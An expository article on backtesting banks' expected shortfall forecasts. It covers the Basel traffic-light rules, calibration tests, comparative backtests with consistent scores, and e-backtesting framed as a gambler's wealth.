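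A safer way to pool is to average the score differences across all series each day and treat the result as one observation. Arnold and colleagues did this for nine methods of forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations. The daily averages reflect any dependence between stations, so it doesn't have to be modeled. But pooling compares how well the methods do on average rather than at a given station. In the pooled comparison, no method returned after dropping out, whereas at 110 individual stations at least one did, often after the weather service had updated its underlying model.

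Pooling helps most when extremes are local, such as hailstorms in distant regions or equipment failures at separate plants, and least when one event causes all of them. A calm year on one stock market is often calm on the others, so the less cautious model may score better on all seven indices at once. All seven results then come from the absence of the same crisis, so they aren't independent confirmations. Pooling also doesn't remove the asymmetry for ES, because a loss rare enough to be missing from one record can be missing from all of them.

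## Does a bank supervisor need an elicitable risk measure?

A supervisor can check whether a bank's expected shortfall (ES) forecasts are too low even though ES is not elicitable. The supervisor needs a strictly consistent score only to decide which of two models forecasts better. Many people confused these two tasks after Gneiting proved in 2011 that ES has no such score. The confusion mattered because the Basel Committee was about to base capital requirements on ES.

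### The Basel rules

In October 2013 the Committee proposed replacing value-at-risk (VaR) at the 99% level with ES at the 97.5% level when calculating the capital banks hold against trading losses. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change mainly affects banks whose losses have heavier tails. The proposal kept VaR for backtesting, which critics took as a sign that nobody could backtest ES.

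The Committee's 2019 standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, keeps this split. A bank counts the days in the past 250 on which its loss exceeded its 99% VaR forecast, and the count determines a multiplier for its ES-based capital.

| Exceedances | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

A trading desk also loses permission to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceedances at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level within a year.

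Japan and Canada had introduced the new market-risk rules by spring 2024, and Switzerland followed in January 2025. The European Union postponed them to January 2027. The United Kingdom chose the same date but proposed in 2025 to delay the rules for banks' own models, which use ES, until 2028. US agencies published a proposal in 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

An accurate model falls in the green zone 89% of the time. A model whose VaR is exceeded twice as often as it should be still falls there 44% of the time. The exceedance count also doesn't measure the size of losses. The uniform loss and the altered loss from earlier sections both have a VaR of 90 at τ = 0.1, so a bank facing the altered loss could report an ES of 95 instead of 545 without changing its exceedance count.

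### Checking one bank's forecasts

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and Backtesting*, describe the Basel count as a calibration test, which checks whether the average of an identification function is further from zero than chance would explain. For VaR, this average depends only on the share of days with an exceedance. If one-day forecasts are correct, exceedances occur independently and with the same probability each day, whatever the loss distribution and however it changes from day to day.

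*Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Székely, 2014) concludes that elicitability is useful for selecting models but irrelevant to validating them. Supervisors backtest VaR by counting the losses that exceed it, not by scoring it, even though it is elicitable. A bank's average score does not show whether its forecasts are right, because the score of a correct forecast depends on the unknown loss distribution. For example, a correct VaR of 90 has an expected pinball score of 4.5 for the uniform loss and 45 for the altered loss. A supervisor also cannot rank two banks by their scores, because the banks hold different portfolios.

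They also proposed three tests for ES. The one that needs the least data is, in terms of losses,

Z = 1 − (1/(Tτ)) Σ Yₜ 1{Yₜ > qₜ}/eₜ,

where T is the number of days, Yₜ is the loss on day t, and qₜ and eₜ are the reported VaR and ES. If both reports are correct, losses beyond VaR contribute τ times ES per day on average, so Z has expected value zero. A negative Z suggests that the bank understates its risk.

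With 250 days and τ = 0.025, Tτ is 6.25. Nine exceedances that average exactly the reported ES give a Z of −0.44. If they average 1.3 times the reported ES, Z is −0.87. Acerbi and Székely found that thresholds of −0.7 and −1.8 correspond to significance levels of about 5% and 0.01% for a wide range of loss distributions. Extremely heavy tails need lower thresholds, especially at the stricter level. With fixed thresholds, a supervisor needs only the reported ES and the size of any exceedance each day, not the bank's whole forecast distribution.

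Another of their tests, run after a separate check of VaR, averages the ratio of the loss to the reported ES over the days with an exceedance. The table shows how often each test detected a faulty model in simulations of 250 days, at a significance level of about 4%. In the heavy-tailed case, losses follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, but the bank assumed a nearly normal one.

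| Fault in the bank's model | Z | Average size of exceedances | 99% VaR count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses 22% larger than forecast | 52% | – | 37% |
| Heavier tail, same variance | 12% | – | 12% |
| Heavier tail, same 97.5% VaR | 39% | 92% | 34% |

ES tests can be more powerful than the Basel count, but the best test depends on the fault. In the second row, only the third test, which uses the whole forecast distribution, did much better, at 49%.

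Z can also miss an ES that is too low. Suppose a bank facing the altered loss, with a true VaR of 90 and ES of 545, reports 442 for both. The expected value of Z is then zero, although the reported ES is 19% too low. The VaR count would not reveal the problem either, since losses exceed 442 on only 6% of days and 10% is permitted. Acerbi and Székely's guarantee does not apply here because it assumes that the reported VaR is not too high.

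Their main claim, that a supervisor can validate a measure that is not elicitable, still holds. But ES has no identification function, because a functional with one must have convex level sets and those of ES are not convex. The supervisor therefore needs a VaR report or further assumptions to check an ES forecast. Researchers now test ES forecasts routinely. For example, *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) checks its ES forecasts with the Basel traffic-light test, two tests by Acerbi and Székely, and one by Du and Escanciano.

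### The case for comparing models

A calibration test can pass a model that leaves out useful information. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) shows this with a simulation in which each day's outcome is the sum of two independent standard normal amounts. The informed model uses one of the amounts, which is available in advance, while the uninformed model uses only the correct long-run distribution of outcomes. The table shows the results for 10,000 simulated records of 250 days each. In the comparative test, the bank uses one of the models and the supervisor uses the other as a benchmark.

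| Test | Informed bank: green | Informed bank: red | Uninformed bank: green | Uninformed bank: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR count | 89% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Calibration of 97.5% ES | 94% | 0.02% | 94% | 0.02% |
| Comparison of (VaR, ES) | 87% | 0% | 0% | 87% |

The calibration tests do not distinguish between the two models, but the comparison nearly always identifies the better one. Real models rarely differ this much. The informed model here has advance information that accounts for half of the variance.

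The comparative backtest works as follows:

1. The supervisor chooses a standard model and a strictly consistent score, such as FZ0 for VaR and ES.
2. Both models forecast the bank's loss each day, and the supervisor subtracts the standard model's score from the bank's.
3. She divides the average difference by its standard error, as in the Diebold–Mariano test.
4. If the result is above 1.645, the bank's model is significantly worse at the 5% level and falls in the red zone. If it is below −1.645, the model is significantly better and falls in the green zone. Anything in between is yellow.

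The burden of proof determines the outcome in the yellow zone. A yellow result is a pass if the supervisor has to show that the bank's model is worse, but a fail if the bank has to show that its model is better. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting favour putting the burden on the bank, and compare this with the rule that a new medicine must be proven in clinical trials. The Basel zones, by contrast, reflect degrees of evidence against the single hypothesis that the bank's model is correct.

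Nolde and Ziegel note that a prudent supervisor could also reverse the burden of proof in the VaR count and require evidence that VaR is not too low. No bank could provide this evidence at the 5% level with 250 days of data, because a bank whose losses exceed VaR 1% of the time has an 8% chance of recording no exceedances in that period. A bank would need 299 days without an exceedance.

### Results for the NASDAQ index

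Nolde and Ziegel argue that calibration tests alone encourage banks to look for the model that passes with the least capital. In a simulation of 5,000 days, one model wrongly assumed normal shocks when estimating volatility. Losses exceeded its 99% VaR on 1.0% of days, as they should, but it ranked fifth of ten models on the pinball score. Another model overstated the 97.5% ES by more than a third on average and passed the one-sided calibration tests, but ranked ninth on FZ0.

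They then compared six models on 10,920 daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite index, taken from a series running from 1971 to 2016. Each model estimates current volatility by assuming either normal or skewed, heavy-tailed shocks. It then estimates the tail from the assumed distribution, from past shocks, or from extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest shocks. The table shows p-values for two calibration tests of VaR and ES at the 97.5% level. The simple test uses only average errors, while the general test weights the errors by the model's current forecasts and volatility.

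| Shocks | Source of the tail | Simple test | General test | FZ0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Assumed distribution | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.049 |
| Normal | Past shocks | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.964 |
| Normal | Extreme value theory | 0.261 | 0.015 | 0.961 |
| Skewed | Assumed distribution | 0.001 | 0.248 | 0.969 |
| Skewed | Past shocks | 0.139 | 0.067 | 0.962 |
| Skewed | Extreme value theory | 0.327 | 0.117 | 0.960 |

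The two models that took the tail from an assumed distribution fell in the red zone when compared with most of the others. Nolde and Ziegel found it puzzling that the general test rejected the model with the second-best score.

They recommend that the Committee use both kinds of test in two stages. A bank's model would first have to pass a simple calibration test, and the supervisor would then use FZ0 to compare it with a standard model.

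### Objections to the two-stage scheme

A calibration test in the first stage can eliminate the best forecaster before any forecasts are compared. In the S&P 500 study by Dimitriadis and Puke, for example, only historical simulation would have reached the second stage, and it had the worst score of the models. A supervisor could avoid this by treating a failed test as a warning, or by rejecting only models that clearly understate risk.

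The second stage requires a standard model that the rules do not yet include. Basel's standardised approach sets an amount of capital but, as Nolde and Ziegel point out, produces no forecasts to score. The Committee would have to choose a forecasting method and have someone run it on every bank's portfolio. Nolde and Ziegel suggest volatility-adjusted historical simulation, the method in the fifth row of the NASDAQ table. A green result would then show only that a bank's model beats this benchmark, not that its ES is adequate, and a red result would not show whether the VaR or the ES forecast was at fault.

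A year of data is also too short. Nolde and Ziegel needed at least 1,000 days for reasonably stable rankings, and they warn that small samples can distort both kinds of test. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) shows that the normal approximation behind the comparative test fails when the expected number of exceedances stays small.

This undermines the main advantage of reversing the burden of proof, which is that it limits how often an inferior model passes. In Bauer's one-year simulations of 99% VaR and ES, a bank that understated the tail would have landed in the green zone in at least 10.5% of records when compared with the true model. The scheme is meant to keep that rate to at most 5%.

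Calibration tests cannot identify the more accurate model, as advocates of comparative backtests argue. But a supervisor can trust a green result from a comparative backtest only if it uses several years of data or critical values adjusted for the small number of exceedances.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Supervisors would also like to act before a fixed test period ends. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, make this possible with a gambler like the one behind confidence sequences, who here bets that the bank understates its risk. Each day, a stake of 1 pays

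X = (y − q)₊ / (τ(e − q)),

where y is the loss, q the reported VaR and e the reported ES. If both reports are correct, the expected payoff is 1, so the bet is fair. If the reported ES is too low, the expected payoff is above 1 for every q below e, because q + E[(Y − q)₊]/τ is never below the true ES.

The gambler starts with wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it each day, so her wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ + λX. If the bank's VaR is correct and its ES is not too low, her wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, whatever the distribution of losses. The supervisor can therefore check her wealth every day without raising that limit.

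Suppose a bank faces the uniform loss, with τ = 0.1, and reports (90, 92) instead of the correct (90, 95). With a stake of 5%, the gambler loses 5% of her wealth on a day without an exceedance, but a bank loss of 98 triples her wealth. Her wealth typically grows by 2.7% a day and reaches 10 after about 90 days. If the bank reports (90, 95), her wealth typically shrinks by 1.1% a day. At τ = 0.025 exceedances are rarer, so evidence builds up more slowly.

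Wang and colleagues set each day's stake to the fraction that would have earned the most on past data. They suggest alarm levels of 2, 5 and 10 for minor, substantial and strong evidence. The false alarm rates at these levels are guaranteed to be at most 50%, 20% and 10%, but the actual rates are usually much lower in records of moderate length.

The method also detects the bank that used a high VaR to hide a low ES. If that bank reports a VaR of 400 and an ES of 442 for the altered loss, the expected payoff is 4.7. If it reports 442 for both, any loss above 442 makes the payoff infinite. However, a bank could overstate its risk for a while to reduce the gambler's wealth, and then understate it. Wang and colleagues discuss ways to counter this strategy.

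Their test still needs a VaR forecast. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes this requirement by assuming a model for how losses change over time. In effect, it tracks a separate gambler's wealth for every plausible combination of the model's parameters and the unknown VaR, and counts only the lowest. This preserves the limit on false alarms, but the supervisor has to trust the time-series model.

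Neither method compares two models, so neither needs a consistent score. They support Acerbi and Székely's view that a supervisor can validate ES without one.

### Betting on which model is better

*Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures* (Jiao, Wang and Zhao, 2025) extends the idea to comparisons, which require a consistent score. One gambler bets that the bank's model is worse than the standard model. Each day, her wealth is multiplied by 1 + λd, where d is the bank's score minus the standard model's. A second gambler bets that the bank's model is better, and her wealth is multiplied by 1 − λd. Each can choose a new λ every day.

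The hypothesis that each gambler bets against is strict. The first tests whether the bank's model is at least as good as the standard model every single day, given what was known beforehand, and the second tests the reverse. If one model is better in calm periods and the other in crises, both gamblers can become rich. Jiao and colleagues therefore modify the three zones:

- Red: only the first gambler reaches the threshold, which is 20 for a 5% test.
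- Green: only the second gambler reaches it.
- Yellow: both reach it, or neither does.

If both gamblers reach the threshold, the supervisor can still check whose wealth peaked higher or who reached the threshold first. Jiao and colleagues call this weak dominance. It gives her more information than a yellow result alone, but the 5% error limit applies to each gambler's own hypothesis, not to this tie-break.

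Wealth must never become negative, so λ has to be small enough for the worst possible day. To guarantee this, Jiao and colleagues assume that losses lie between −M and M for some known M. A bank needs such a bound to prove that its lower ES forecast is better, though comparisons of VaR alone don't require one.

Suppose the bank correctly reports (90, 95) for the uniform loss, the standard model reports (90, 110), and the supervisor uses FZ0. On a day without an exceedance, the bank's score is better by 0.017. If M is 100, the second gambler can gain up to 14% on such a day. If M is 1,000, she can gain at most 0.13%, so even with no exceedances she would need about nine years to reach 20. The supervisor loses the guarantee if M is too low, but if she sets it high to be safe, a bank with a lower ES may never reach the green zone.
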